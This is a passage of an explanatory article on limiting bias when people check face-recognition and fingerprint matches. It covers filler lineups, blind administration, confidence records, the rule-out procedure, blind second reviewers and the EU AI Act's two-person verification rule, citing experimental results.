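Seeing the candidate can also help a reviewer notice something real. Green's first reading was wrong for one of the five points he changed, so a ban on all changes would sometimes preserve mistakes. A better rule is to allow changes, keep the first reading on record, and give little weight to any change that has no support apart from the candidate.

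Workload is a serious problem for fingerprint laboratories. The Inspector General warned that the FBI could not fully document crime-scene prints without many more staff or fewer cases. Much of the work would be wasted, because many computer searches lead to no identification. The office therefore suggested letting examiners look quickly through the candidates, set a promising one aside, and only then document the crime-scene print. The FBI rejected this exception. It was probably right, because even a quick look at a candidate can influence what an examiner finds in a blurred print.

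The extra time may be easier to accept in a face search, because the reviewer describes the probe image only once, however many candidates the software returns. A few minutes of writing adds little to the time needed to compare 25 or more faces, although it would be too slow for a border gate.

A small police department may have nobody to spare as a case manager, but one person can follow the simplest part of the 2008 proposal, which only changes the order of work. The software could help by locking the candidate list until the reviewer submits a description, and by saving that description so that nobody can edit it. A detective who reviews their own case would still know about the suspect, so a small department would do better to exchange comparisons with a neighboring one.

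People also disagree about what is relevant. Suppose the police can estimate the thief's height because he walked past a door frame, and the file gives the candidate's height. This is good evidence about whether the candidate is the thief, but a reviewer does not need it to compare two faces. The case manager can avoid the argument by revealing the height only after the reviewer has recorded a conclusion about the faces. If the conclusion then changes, the detective can see what it was before.

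## Adding alternatives known to be wrong

A reviewer who follows sequential unmasking still makes a one-to-one comparison, which has the same weaknesses as a showup. The usual remedy with witnesses is to hold a lineup instead.

Wells, Wilford and Smalarz (2013), in *Forensic science testing*, proposed that forensic laboratories use lineups too, and called this the filler-control method. Someone other than the reviewer mixes the candidate with several fillers in random order. The reviewer compares each with the evidence, then chooses one or says that none match. Other researchers call such a set an evidence lineup.

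### What the fillers do

Fillers hide which option is the candidate. Suppose a detective tells a reviewer that the suspect confessed. In a one-to-one comparison, the reviewer may then accept a weaker resemblance. In a lineup, the reviewer may be more willing to choose someone, but doesn't know which of the six faces is the suspect's. Fillers only work if nothing else identifies the candidate, as a driver's license photo among five booking photos would.

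Fillers also draw off some of the mistaken choices, an effect called filler siphoning. It helps because it is uneven. The right person should usually look more like the probe image than any filler does, and so loses few choices to them. A wrong candidate has no such advantage if the fillers are good. The reviewer therefore does not have to become any better at telling faces apart for the method to work. (A rival theory, diagnostic feature detection, holds that witnesses do get better at it, because seeing the faces together lets them ignore the features that everyone shares.)

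Finally, a filler choice exposes an error immediately, whereas an error in a one-to-one comparison may surface years later or never. Witnesses often choose fillers, in an estimated 24% of police lineups according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. Wells, Wilford and Smalarz hoped that laboratories could use filler choices to estimate error rates in real casework, and that examiners who learned of their mistakes would become less overconfident.

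### One face or six

In *Face Matching Lineups*, Yuen (2024) compared the two methods in an experiment with 541 undergraduates. They played investigators and judged 28 stills from staged crime videos, half in one-to-one comparisons and half with lineups of six photographs. The photographs included the person in the still in half of the comparisons and half of the lineups. Yuen cropped the stills to show people from the waist up and blurred them slightly. The still and the photographs stayed on the screen for as long as the students wanted, so the students did not have to remember a face.

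When the right person was absent, all six people in the lineup were fillers, and none was designated the suspect. In the one-to-one comparisons, each of those six faces was the only candidate in turn, so both methods used the same faces.

| | One-to-one comparison | Lineup of six |
|---|---|---|
| Right person present: students chose that person | 83% | 65% |
| Right person present: students chose a filler | Not possible | 22% |
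| Right person present: students chose nobody | 17% | 13% |
| Right person absent: students chose someone | 20% | 59% |
| Right person absent: students chose nobody | 80% | 41% |

Students made many more mistakes with the lineups, as expected, because each one gave them six faces they could get wrong. If they had judged the six separately and accepted each one 20% of the time, they would have chosen someone in about 74% of the lineups. But choosing a filler doesn't lead to an arrest. The error that matters is choosing an innocent candidate, and Yuen estimated in two ways how often students would have made it.

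The simpler estimate assumes that all six faces were equally plausible. An innocent candidate then gets a sixth of the wrong choices:

59% / 6 ≈ 10%

This is half the 20% risk in a one-to-one comparison. In practice, though, some faces in a lineup attract many more choices than others. Researchers measure this with the effective size, the number of options that are plausible. Yuen used a formula by Tredoux:

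E = 1 / (q₁² + q₂² + … + q₆²)

Here *q₁* to *q₆* are the shares of choices each face gets. If every face gets a sixth, *E* is 6. If two faces get 45% each and the other four get 2.5% each, *E* is about 2.5, although the lineup has six photographs.

The lineups in the experiment had effective sizes from 1.42 to 5.01, with an average of 2.89. Dividing 59% by 2.89 gives an estimated risk of about 20%. Yuen's figure is 23% because she divided by each lineup's effective size before averaging, which gives more weight to lineups with small effective sizes. For example, if students choose someone 59% of the time in two lineups with effective sizes of 1.42 and 5.01, the estimated risks are 42% and 12%. Their average is 27%, but dividing 59% by the average size would give only 18%.

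To compare the methods, Yuen used positive predictive value, which is the share of identifications of the candidate that are correct:

PPV = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

In this formula, *p* is the share of candidates who are the right person, *H* is how often reviewers identify a right candidate, and *F* is how often they identify a wrong one. Yuen's figures assume that half the candidates are right. The last column below gives the formula's results for a harder case, in which only one in ten is right.

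| Method | Right candidate identified | Innocent candidate identified | PPV if half are right | PPV if one in ten is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one comparison | 83% | 20% | 82% | 32% |
| Lineup, all six plausible | 65% | 10% | 85% | 42% |
| Lineup, measured effective size | 65% | 23% | 74% | 24% |

(Yuen averaged the PPV over participants, so her figures differ slightly from what the formula gives for the overall rates.)

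Yuen concludes that lineups have an advantage only if they are perfectly fair, but the second estimate may understate their benefit. It assumes that the innocent candidate is one of the roughly three plausible faces in each lineup, while the 20% for one-to-one comparisons is an average over all six faces, including those that fooled hardly anyone. Shown alone, a plausible face would presumably have fooled students more than 20% of the time, and about 40% of the time if the implausible faces fooled nobody. For an innocent candidate picked at random from the six, the risk in a lineup is exactly a sixth of 59%, however unevenly students spread their choices.

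Steblay and Wells (2020) point out in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups* that effective size also does not measure the risk to one particular person. In the example with two popular faces, the suspect could be one of those two or one of the four that nearly everyone ignored. Another measure, functional size, is the number of people who made a choice divided by the number who chose the suspect. It would be about 2.2 if the suspect were either of the popular faces and 40 if the suspect were any of the others.

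The students might also have done worse with one-to-one comparisons in a real investigation, where they could have known about a confession or an arrest record. The experiment gave them no such information, so it did not test how well fillers hide which person is the candidate. But the students were not professionals, and each still image showed the culprit from the front, which a camera near the ceiling would not. In an earlier conference poster, *Defendant-Culprit Matching*, Lauher, Moody and colleagues (2017) reported that fillers also reduced false identifications when people compared a defendant with someone on video, as jurors may have to do.

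### Why a lookalike may fare worse

Because a face search selects for resemblance, an innocent candidate may well look more like the person in the probe image than any of the fillers do. The estimate of 23% assumes only that the candidate is as plausible as the other plausible faces. If a lookalike attracted half of all the wrong choices, the risk would be

59% × 0.5 ≈ 30%

and the PPV would fall to about 68%, even with half the candidates right. In the extreme case, the lookalike is the only plausible face, the effective size is 1, and the reviewer is in effect making a one-to-one comparison with five irrelevant photographs beside it. The reviewer's choice may then look more trustworthy than it is, because it came from a lineup.

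Adding more fillers of the same quality may not help. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* simulated how witnesses would judge one, three, six or twelve faces when an innocent suspect resembled the culprit more than the fillers did. If the fillers were poor or only fair matches to the culprit, their number made no difference to how well the simulated witnesses told guilty suspects from innocent ones.

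### Tests with fingerprints

Most other tests of the method have used fingerprints. *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* (Quigley-McBride and Wells, 2017) presented it as a way to keep case information from affecting judgements of the suspect's sample. In the full study, published in 2018, fillers reduced wrong matches and slightly reduced correct ones. Yuen notes that participants did not answer "no match" more often when that was correct. They made mistakes as before, but some of these were now matches to fillers.

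In *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, Quigley-McBride (2020) repeated the test with novices and again found that fillers made suggestive case information less influential. In a second experiment, using lineups only to verify an earlier conclusion also reduced wrong matches.

*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* is the most detailed of these tests. This 2025 study used 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students, most of whom had some fingerprint training. Each judged eight crime-scene prints, half of which matched the suspect's print. Some participants saw only the suspect's print, and others saw it among three fillers that a computer had identified as close non-matches. Participants who chose a filler learned right away that they were wrong.

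| | Undergraduates, one print | Undergraduates, lineup | Forensic students, one print | Forensic students, lineup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Correctly answered "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a suspect match | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

A match with the suspect was therefore better evidence when it came from a lineup, but participants made far fewer correct ones. The lineups were also kind to innocent suspects. With four similar prints, an innocent suspect's print should get a quarter of the wrong choices, but it got only 18% among undergraduates and 15% among forensic students. If it had got a quarter, the likelihood ratio for undergraduates would have been about 2.1, barely better than with one print. (A more tempting innocent print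 would probably have misled more people in the one-to-one comparison as well.)

Fillers did not reduce overconfidence, despite hopes that they would. Participants' confidence in their matches was about right on average with one print, but 28 percentage points too high in both groups with lineups. It did not become more accurate over the eight trials, despite frequent corrections. The researchers suggest that this is because the task was harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks. An examiner who got such feedback for years might learn more from it than participants did in eight trials.

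This overconfidence is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the errors counted were choices of fillers in sets with no matching print, and the police would know to disregard those. Among undergraduates who matched the suspect's print with more than 90% confidence, 93% were right when they saw a lineup, compared with 75% when they saw only one print. Forensic students showed a similar gap, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

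Experienced examiners responded differently from the students. Kukucka, Dror and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, gave 43 examiners either single prints or lineups. Examiners given lineups made fewer correct identifications and more often answered "inconclusive", an option the students did not have. Errors were rare, but the lineups revealed some that would have gone unnoticed in a one-to-one comparison. Fillers help less when a reviewer seldom makes mistakes, so the students' large reductions in wrong matches probably overstate the benefit for such experts.

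### How to choose the fillers

Police often fail to keep a suspect from standing out in a lineup, even though they know they should. Steblay and Wells examined 365 real lineups from eight American cities. For most of them, the researchers gave the witness's description to people who had never seen the culprit and asked them to guess which person was the suspect. In a fair lineup of six, about a sixth should guess correctly. In 41% of the lineups, significantly more than that did, so the lineup was biased against the suspect. In another 20%, significantly fewer did. The police knew that researchers were collecting these lineups, and many had been trained to build them.

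An average can hide this problem. In one group of 190 lineups, an average of 21% of guesses fell on the suspect, close to the ideal of 17%, but the figure for individual lineups ranged from 0% to 79%. A police force therefore has to check each lineup separately to know whether it is fair.

Police usually choose fillers who either resemble the suspect or fit the description of the culprit. Choosing by description leaves room for differences in features that nobody described, such as eyebrow shape, and these differences can help a witness recognize the culprit. Carlson and Carlson (2025), in *A Systematic Investigation of Lineup Composition and Fairness*, recommend choosing by description, based on a large program of experiments with witnesses in which accuracy fell when the faces in a lineup became too alike.

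A lineup is fair but useless if the fillers look so much like the culprit that a reviewer cannot tell them apart in a blurred image. The culprit then gets only a sixth of the choices, just as an innocent person would.

A lookalike found through a face search still needs closer fillers than an ordinary suspect does. *Suspect-filler similarity* (2026) tested this with culprits who had a distinctive facial feature. The fillers had either an identical copy of the feature or a similar but different one. When the innocent suspect's feature merely fitted the description of the culprit's, similar features worked better, increasing correct identifications without increasing false ones. But when the innocent suspect's feature was identical to the culprit's, identical copies worked better. A face search makes an identical feature more likely.

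Using software to find the fillers could save work, but the results so far are mixed. In a University of Bristol thesis, *Is eyewitness memory better when a Face Recognition System selects the lineup* (2025), 3,000 people watched a mock crime and then viewed a lineup. They made more false identifications when software had assessed how similar the fillers were to the suspect than when humans had chosen the fillers, whether or not the fillers closely resembled the suspect. The software apparently measures similarity differently from how people judge it.

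The size of the database matters too. In *Examining the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Fingerprint Lineups using Fingerprint Matching Techniques*, Huang used software to build fingerprint lineups from a database of about 1,900 prints. The lineups looked difficult to a novice, but an expert finished each in under two minutes, and one in nine seconds. The ridges of all four prints in that lineup slanted the opposite way from those of the crime-scene print.

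Very large databases can cause the opposite problem. Huang cites an experiment by Bergold and Heaton in which fillers from 125,000 photographs led to more errors than fillers from 5,000 or 25,000. He also thinks the fingerprint lineups in Kukucka and colleagues' experiment were too hard because the fillers came from a very large database. He says examiners chose a wrong print in non-matching lineups more often than they chose the right one in matching lineups. This is hard to reconcile with Kukucka and colleagues' own summary, in which errors were rare. But fillers that were too similar could help explain why the examiners made fewer correct identifications.

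For a face search, the best approach may be to find the fillers the same way the police found the candidate. Yuen reports Wells's suggestion to run the probe image through a face recognition system in another location and take the fillers from its results. An innocent candidate would then have no particular reason to resemble the probe image more than the fillers do. The two systems' galleries should be similar in size, since the Notre Dame experiment showed that larger galleries tend to produce closer lookalikes. Nobody has yet tested whether this method makes lineups fair without making them too difficult.

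Choosing a filler is certainly an error only if that person could not be guilty. Living elsewhere does not prove innocence, because criminals travel. Huang's examples of safer choices include people who were in prison at the time of the crime or had already died. The photographs also have to look alike in other respects. Yuen's lineups had plain backgrounds and no visible clothing, and the culprits' pictures had been reduced to the quality of the fillers'.

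Whoever chooses the fillers should probably not see the candidate first. In *Lineup Construction Methods*, Elkins (2026) had two groups choose fillers based on a description of the culprit, but also showed one group the suspect's photograph. Seeing the photograph made little difference to how fair the lineups were by the usual test, but witnesses told guilty suspects from innocent ones better when the person choosing the fillers had not seen it.

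In a face search, this person could work from the probe image and the reviewer's written description of it. The case manager would then add the candidate and check that it does not stand out. A very close lookalike creates a conflict because it may stand out, and correcting that means choosing new fillers with that face in mind. The case manager could instead ask for more fillers that resemble the probe image, without revealing the candidate.

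### Labor, resistance and missed identifications

A lineup takes time to build and gives the reviewer more faces to compare. If an examiner normally compares 25 candidates, five fillers for each would add 125 faces. It makes more sense to use a lineup once, when a second reviewer verifies the chosen candidate. Yuen recommends this for face comparisons, and Quigley-McBride's second experiment supports it for fingerprints. Under this procedure, the peer reviewer in Robert Williams's case would have received his photograph among five others, without being told which one Jennifer Coulson had picked.

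Smaller lineups would reduce the work further. In an experiment that Carlson and Carlson describe, witnesses did as well with three photographs as with six, nine or twelve. Nobody knows yet whether this holds for reviewers comparing photographs. With only two fillers, one badly chosen filler would leave little protection.

Pena writes in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience, and Stimulus Material on Forensic Evidence Analysis* that practitioners have also not been receptive to reforms of this kind, partly because many of the studies tested untrained students. That complaint is fair for most of the experiments on fillers. The one with experienced examiners gives the practitioners some support, since lineups reduced correct identifications and errors were already rare without them. But a laboratory that uses only one-to-one comparisons has no direct way to find out whether its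 own examiners are that accurate.

Examiners may also answer "inconclusive" more often to avoid choosing a filler. That may be the right answer for a dark or blurred image, but if the image is clear, the examiner could be putting their reputation ahead of the investigation. A laboratory could reduce this temptation by considering whether the image was difficult before treating an occasional filler choice as misconduct.

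If a witness chooses a filler, the police should also count that as modest evidence that the candidate is innocent. If one of the six faces in Yuen's lineups were an innocent candidate, students would choose one of the five fillers about 49% of the time, about twice the 22% when the right person was there.

However, adding faces known to be wrong makes "no match" weaker evidence of innocence. When Yuen's students rejected a single face with high confidence, they were right 92% of the time, but this fell to 78% when they rejected a whole lineup. Their confidence in rejecting six faces did not show how sure they were about any one of them. In the rule-out procedure, witnesses are asked about each remaining face separately, which recovers part of this information.

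The most serious objection is that fillers lead reviewers to miss more of the right people. In Yuen's experiment, correct identifications fell by 18 percentage points. If the lineups were fair, wrong identifications fell by 10. Suppose that a wrong identification is *k* times as bad as a missed one. The lineup is then the better choice when

10*k*(1 − *p*) > 18*p*

If half the candidates are right, a fair lineup is better than a one-to-one comparison only when *k* is above 1.8. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If *k* is set to 10 to match his ratio, a fair lineup is better unless more than about 85% of candidates are right, which may well be the case for a clear image and a recent algorithm. If the fillers are so poor that the number of wrong identifications stays the same, a lineup only reduces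 the number of correct ones, and a one-to-one comparison is better however high *k* is.

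## Blinding those who run or repeat the check, and recording the answer

Well-chosen photographs offer little protection if the officer running the lineup reveals which one is the suspect's. The National Academies list gaze, posture and facial expression among the signals that a witness, who usually wants to help, can pick up from an officer who knows. Ordinary remarks can also reveal the suspect. Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, which summarizes a 2017 review by the psychologists Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo, describes an officer who tells witnesses to take their time when they look at the suspect, and to make sure they see all the photographs when they look at a filler. An officer may do this without trying to cheat, or even without noticing.

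The usual remedy is blind administration, in which the person running the lineup does not know who the suspect is. Researchers call such a lineup double-blind, because the witness does not know either. If the administrator knows, the lineup is single-blind.

### How much the administrator's knowledge matters

Greathouse and Kovera (2008), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, tested whether it matters if the person running a lineup knows who the suspect is. They used 234 pairs of people, with one acting as the witness and the other running the lineup. Administrators who knew which person was the suspect gave more hints. Their knowledge increased choices of the suspect most when witnesses saw all the photographs at once and had received biased instructions, which typically imply that the culprit is in the lineup. With biased instructions,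 witnesses also chose fewer fillers (lineup members who are not suspects) when the administrator knew who the suspect was.

Kovera and Evelo conclude that hints mainly lead witnesses who would have chosen a filler to choose the suspect instead. Suppose 100 witnesses view fair lineups of six that do not contain the culprit, and 60 of them choose someone. About 10 will choose the innocent suspect and 50 will choose fillers. If hints move 10 of those 50 to the suspect, twice as many witnesses identify the innocent suspect, even though the total number who choose someone is still 60.

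An administrator's hints seem to matter more when the witness's memory is weak. In *Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence*, witnesses viewed a lineup either 30 minutes or a week after the event. Administrators who knew which person was the suspect led to more mistaken identifications when witnesses had waited a week and saw the photographs all at once. A reviewer with a blurred image presumably also has little to rely on except other people's reactions.

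Single-blind lineups also produce more identifications of guilty suspects. But a witness who follows a hint is only repeating what the police already believed, so the identification adds no independent evidence, even if it is right.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Kovera and Evelo call blind administration the least studied of the lineup reforms, and results vary a lot between experiments. Some found an effect only when witnesses saw the photographs together, and others only when witnesses saw them one at a time. The case for blinding is still strong because it takes little effort and removes a source of error that nobody can measure in a real investigation.

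A blind administrator can still influence a witness. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses’ Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) describes two experiments, with 77 and 238 witnesses, in which the culprit was absent from every lineup. Although the witnesses knew that the administrator did not know who the suspect was, remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2" affected whom they chose and how confident they were. A blind administrator cannot deliberately steer witnesses towards the suspect, but such remarks can turn a passing interest in a face into a choice. It is safer for the administrator to say nothing while the witness is looking.

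### Substitutes for small teams

In a small police department, where every officer may know who the suspect is, Yates allows a "blinded" procedure: the officer knows the suspect but cannot see which photograph the witness is viewing. If the witness sees one photograph at a time, the officer puts each in its own folder, shuffles the folders, and stands where the photographs are out of sight. If the witness sees them all at once, a computer can show them in random order on a screen that faces away from the officer. An officer who can do neither has to write down why.

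*The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* used two screens, with the administrator's covered so that it showed only the number of the current photograph, from 1 to 8. The study also varied the suspect's position, because an administrator who runs many lineups could otherwise learn where the suspect usually appears. Only the supervisor who had built the lineups knew the positions.

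A face reviewer does not need an administrator, because software can shuffle the photographs, show the instructions and save the answer. The case manager, who knows which face is the candidate, should stay away until the reviewer has finished. Kovera and Evelo mention lineups that were meant to be double-blind but failed because someone who knew which person was the suspect came into the room too early.

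### Instructions before the answer

Witnesses may assume that the police would not hold a lineup unless they had caught someone. A remark like "We found the guy with your credit cards" strengthens that assumption. Telling witnesses that the culprit may or may not be in the lineup is meant to counter it. The jury instruction quoted in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* allows New Jersey judges to tell jurors that leaving out this warning increases the risk of misidentification.

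Yates also has the officer tell the witness that the investigation will continue whether or not they choose anyone, so a witness who recognizes nobody need not feel that they are letting a criminal go. Another instruction, "Do not assume that I know who committed this crime," gives the witness less reason to watch the officer's face.

Before a face search, a reviewer could similarly be told that the gallery may not contain the person in the probe image, that "none of them" is a normal answer, and that the detective will follow other leads whether or not the reviewer picks a face.

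### The first statement of confidence

The National Academies describe a case that shows how much a witness's confidence can change. The victim of a sexual assault picked Uriah Courtney's photograph from a lineup run by an officer who knew Courtney was the suspect. Only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. She called his photograph the "most similar" but said she was "not sure", and put her confidence at 60%. At trial, she said she was sure and would never forget what he looked like. Courtney received a life sentence and served eight years before DNA tests excluded him and pointed to a man who lived near the crime scene.

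Even vague praise from an officer, such as "Nice work!", can make a witness more confident. News reports, conversations with other witnesses, and learning that prosecutors have charged the person they chose can do the same. None of this makes the identification more accurate. Right after the witness makes a choice, and before anyone comments on it, the administrator should therefore ask how confident the witness is and write down the answer in the witness's own words. If the witness says only "I think it's #4", Yates tells the administrator to ask what they mean.

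Researchers disagree about how far to trust a confident first answer. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, compared a field study of Houston police lineups with a laboratory study that copied its main features. They found that highly confident identifications were very reliable in both. When witnesses had seen the culprit under poor conditions, such as from far away, fewer were highly confident, but those few were still usually right. They leave open whether this holds under extremely poor conditions.

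Critics reply that confidence is informative only if the police ran the lineup properly, and that courts often cannot find out whether they did. Confidence can also mislead when the police found the suspect through a face search, because the suspect may be a close lookalike of the culprit. The witness may then feel real recognition and be wrong, and no lineup procedure will prevent that.

Amendola (2026), in *Eyewitness Identification in Law Enforcement*, argues that first statements of confidence are useful in showups too, and that there is little evidence for avoiding showups altogether. The National Academies are less favorable to showups because laboratory studies have found more mistaken identifications with them than with six-person lineups, especially when an innocent suspect resembles the culprit. An innocent suspect found by a face search usually does resemble the culprit, so Amendola's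 argument is weakest in those cases.

In a 2020 survey by the National Policing Institute, 84% of the US police agencies that used photo lineups collected confidence statements, but more than half of all the agencies that responded did not know about the evidence linking initial confidence to accuracy. Only 187 agencies responded, 22.3% of those asked, and they may well have been more interested in the subject than those that did not respond.

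### One attempt, and a record of it

Viewing a lineup changes a witness's memory. A witness who sees an innocent suspect's photograph may later find the face familiar, forget where they saw it, and conclude that it was at the crime. A second lineup then partly tests their memory of the first. This is one reason for the rule against showing a witness the same suspect twice. In Christopher Gatlin's case, the only witness chose someone else, and the detective broke this rule within minutes by having him look again.

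A reviewer can examine the same images again without damaging the evidence, but the second answer is still not independent of the first. If a detective dislikes a reviewer's answer, another reviewer should repeat the comparison, and both answers should stay in the file. Otherwise the detective can keep asking until someone agrees. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of accepting a wrong candidate, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three will accept is

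1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The National Academies, Yates, and Kovera and Evelo favor video recordings of lineups. Kovera and Evelo found that the same witness behavior can lead to different written reports depending on whether the administrator knew who the suspect was. A recording captures hesitations and remarks by the officer. If there is no recording, Yates requires the administrator to write down the witness's words as exactly as possible, along with the order of the photographs, roughly how long the witness took, and the names of everyone present.

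Recording may not prevent hints, though. Kovera and Evelo knew of no evidence that it reduces an administrator's influence, and experiments have had mixed results on whether mock jurors who see suggestive behavior recognize it. A recording is therefore a poor substitute for blinding. For a face search, the software can keep a simpler log of the reviewer's first answer, their confidence, the time and any later changes.

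### Showing the options together or one at a time

In 1985, the psychologists Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells suggested that witnesses who see all the photographs at once (a simultaneous lineup) compare them with each other and choose the one most like the culprit, even if the culprit is absent. They proposed showing one photograph at a time (a sequential lineup), so that witnesses would compare each face with their memory of the culprit. In early experiments, sequential lineups produced a higher ratio of correct to mistaken identifications, and many police forces adopted them.

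The problem is that this ratio also rises when witnesses simply become more cautious. Suppose a witness judges single faces with a *d′* of 1.5, the measure of how well people tell right from wrong candidates. Only the amount of resemblance the witness requires differs between these rows:

| Resemblance required | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
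| Moderate | 84% | 31% | 2.7 |
| High | 50% | 7% | 7.5 |

The witness's memory is equally good in both rows. The police could get the second result from a simultaneous lineup by disregarding hesitant identifications.

Researchers now compare the methods with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. They plot correct against mistaken identifications at every level of confidence, and the better method yields more correct identifications for the same number of mistakes. The National Academies conclude from more than 20 years of such studies that simultaneous lineups have a small but consistent advantage.

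Field studies are harder to interpret because researchers don't know which suspects are guilty. In an Illinois trial with about 700 lineups, described by the National Institute of Justice, witnesses who saw sequential lineups made more false identifications and chose the suspect less often. But the sequential lineups were double-blind, while the simultaneous ones followed the usual practice, so administrators who knew the suspect could have produced the same difference by steering witnesses away from fillers. The Houston study also favored simultaneous lineups, based on a statistical model instead of known guilt or innocence. Wixted and Mickes give this result more weight because it agreed with the laboratory study, where researchers knew who was guilty.

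The main remaining argument for sequential lineups is weak. They may limit the influence of an administrator who knows which person is the suspect, since in both experiments on hints described above, that influence was greatest with simultaneous lineups. But other experiments found the opposite, and blinding the administrator deals with the problem directly.

In the National Policing Institute's survey, 61% of agencies used sequential lineups, 24% used simultaneous ones and 13% allowed either. Yates took no position on which was better in 2017, and the International Association of Chiefs of Police now accepts both. The difference between the two formats is small enough that a police force should probably address blinding first.

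There is less evidence about reviewers. Showing several faces at once also worked better in Naser and colleagues' experiment with the Italian police's system, at least when the right person was absent. A reviewer can still be asked to judge each face separately after seeing them together.

### Asking about every option

The psychologists Andrew Smith and Nydia Ayala developed a way to do this with witnesses, called the rule-out procedure. The witness views a simultaneous lineup, chooses someone or no one, and says how confident they are. They then look again at each photograph they did not choose and say how confident they are that this person is not the culprit.

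This gives the police information that an ordinary lineup doesn't provide. Suppose a witness chooses the second photograph, a filler, with 60% confidence. The police learn that the witness made a mistake, but they learn little about their suspect, who is in the fourth photograph. If the witness then says they are 100% sure that the fourth person is not the culprit, the police have a good reason to look for someone else.

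Lab Manager's *Better Eyewitness Lineup Improves Accuracy, Detecting Innocence* reports that Smith and Ayala tested the procedure with 3,281 people. Participants watched a 90-second video of a mock crime that showed the culprit's face for 45 seconds, then solved word puzzles for four or five minutes before the lineup.

| | Standard lineup | Rule-out procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit absent: witnesses 100% sure in rejecting the suspect | 11% | 43% |
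| Accuracy of such rejections | 81% | 87% |

(In the standard lineup, these witnesses rejected the whole lineup, so they rejected the suspect along with everyone else.)

The procedure's main benefit is that many more witnesses give a useful answer, but more of them also clear a guilty suspect with complete confidence. If half the lineups contained the culprit, these figures imply that about 3% of witnesses who saw a guilty suspect did so in the standard lineup, and about 6% with the rule-out procedure. A confident rejection is good evidence of innocence, but the police should not treat it as proof.

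The same questions suit face matching, where the confidence of Yuen's students in rejecting a whole lineup revealed little about any one face. Separate ratings add only five questions, which take little effort, and would also show whether a reviewer who picked a filler had seriously considered the candidate.

### What a second reviewer adds

Many organizations rely on a colleague to catch the first reviewer's mistakes. In Robert Williams's case, the colleague read Jennifer Coulson's conclusion and agreed with it. In blind verification, the second reviewer receives the images without the first reviewer's conclusion.

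The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group recommends blind verification for face comparisons, as Yuen explains. The first examiner decides whether the image is good enough, compares the faces feature by feature, and weighs the similarities and differences. A second examiner repeats all these steps without knowing the first examiner's opinion.

Some of the best evidence on blind verification comes from a 2011 study in which Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested 169 fingerprint examiners. The examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same person. Several examiners had judged each pair independently, so the researchers could check whether a blind second opinion would have exposed each error. It would have exposed all of the false matches and most of the false exclusions. However, there were only six false matches,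 too few to prove that blind verification catches nearly all of them.

No examiner in that test saw a colleague's conclusion, so it doesn't show how often ordinary verification catches errors. In the Mayfield case, three more experts confirmed the wrong match, and all three knew that an FBI examiner had already made it. The case is a warning, but it doesn't show how often verifiers repeat an error. Howard and colleagues found that a label supposedly from another person swayed people about as much as a computer's, which also suggests that a second opinion is less useful when the person giving it knows the first.

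Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong candidates. The chance that both miss the same one is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If their mistakes are independent, the second factor is also 20%, and the result is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But some candidates are harder to reject than others. Imagine that a quarter of the wrong candidates are close lookalikes, which each reviewer misses 65% of the time, and that each misses only 5% of the others. Each still misses 20% overall:

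0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20

The chance that both miss the same candidate is now

0.25 × 0.65² + 0.75 × 0.05² ≈ 0.11

Two reviewers who never speak to each other would therefore both miss 11%, almost three times as many as the simple calculation suggests. If they always made the same mistakes, they would both miss 20%, and the second reviewer would add nothing. Blinding stops the second reviewer from copying the first, but it doesn't make a lookalike easier to reject.

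Requiring two approvals also loses more of the right candidates. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, and these mistakes are independent, 19% will fail to get both approvals. A disagreement should therefore lead to a closer look, not automatic rejection.

Deleting the first reviewer's conclusion from the file may not be enough to blind the second reviewer. If the second reviewer receives only candidates that the first one approved, they can infer the conclusion from receiving the file. The case manager has to mix in some candidates that the first reviewer rejected, which takes extra work but may also recover a correct candidate that was wrongly rejected.

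### The European Union's two-person rule

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require a second reviewer for some face searches. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for the face of someone in a surveillance image. The organization using the system may not act on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

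The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police searches are therefore not automatically exempt, but a member state can exempt them.

The rule does not apply until December 2, 2027, because an amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved the date for this category of systems. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A police force with an older system could therefore have until 2030, even in a country that makes no exception.

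Article 14(5) does not expressly require the second person to be blind. The word "separately" suggests that each person must make their own comparison, so a supervisor who merely signs a colleague's form would probably not satisfy it. But a person can make a separate comparison after hearing a colleague's conclusion. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, from the Act's explanatory introduction, says that one of the two may be the person operating the system, and that automatically logging their separate verifications in the system could be enough. The operator may already have seen the software's ranking and scores.

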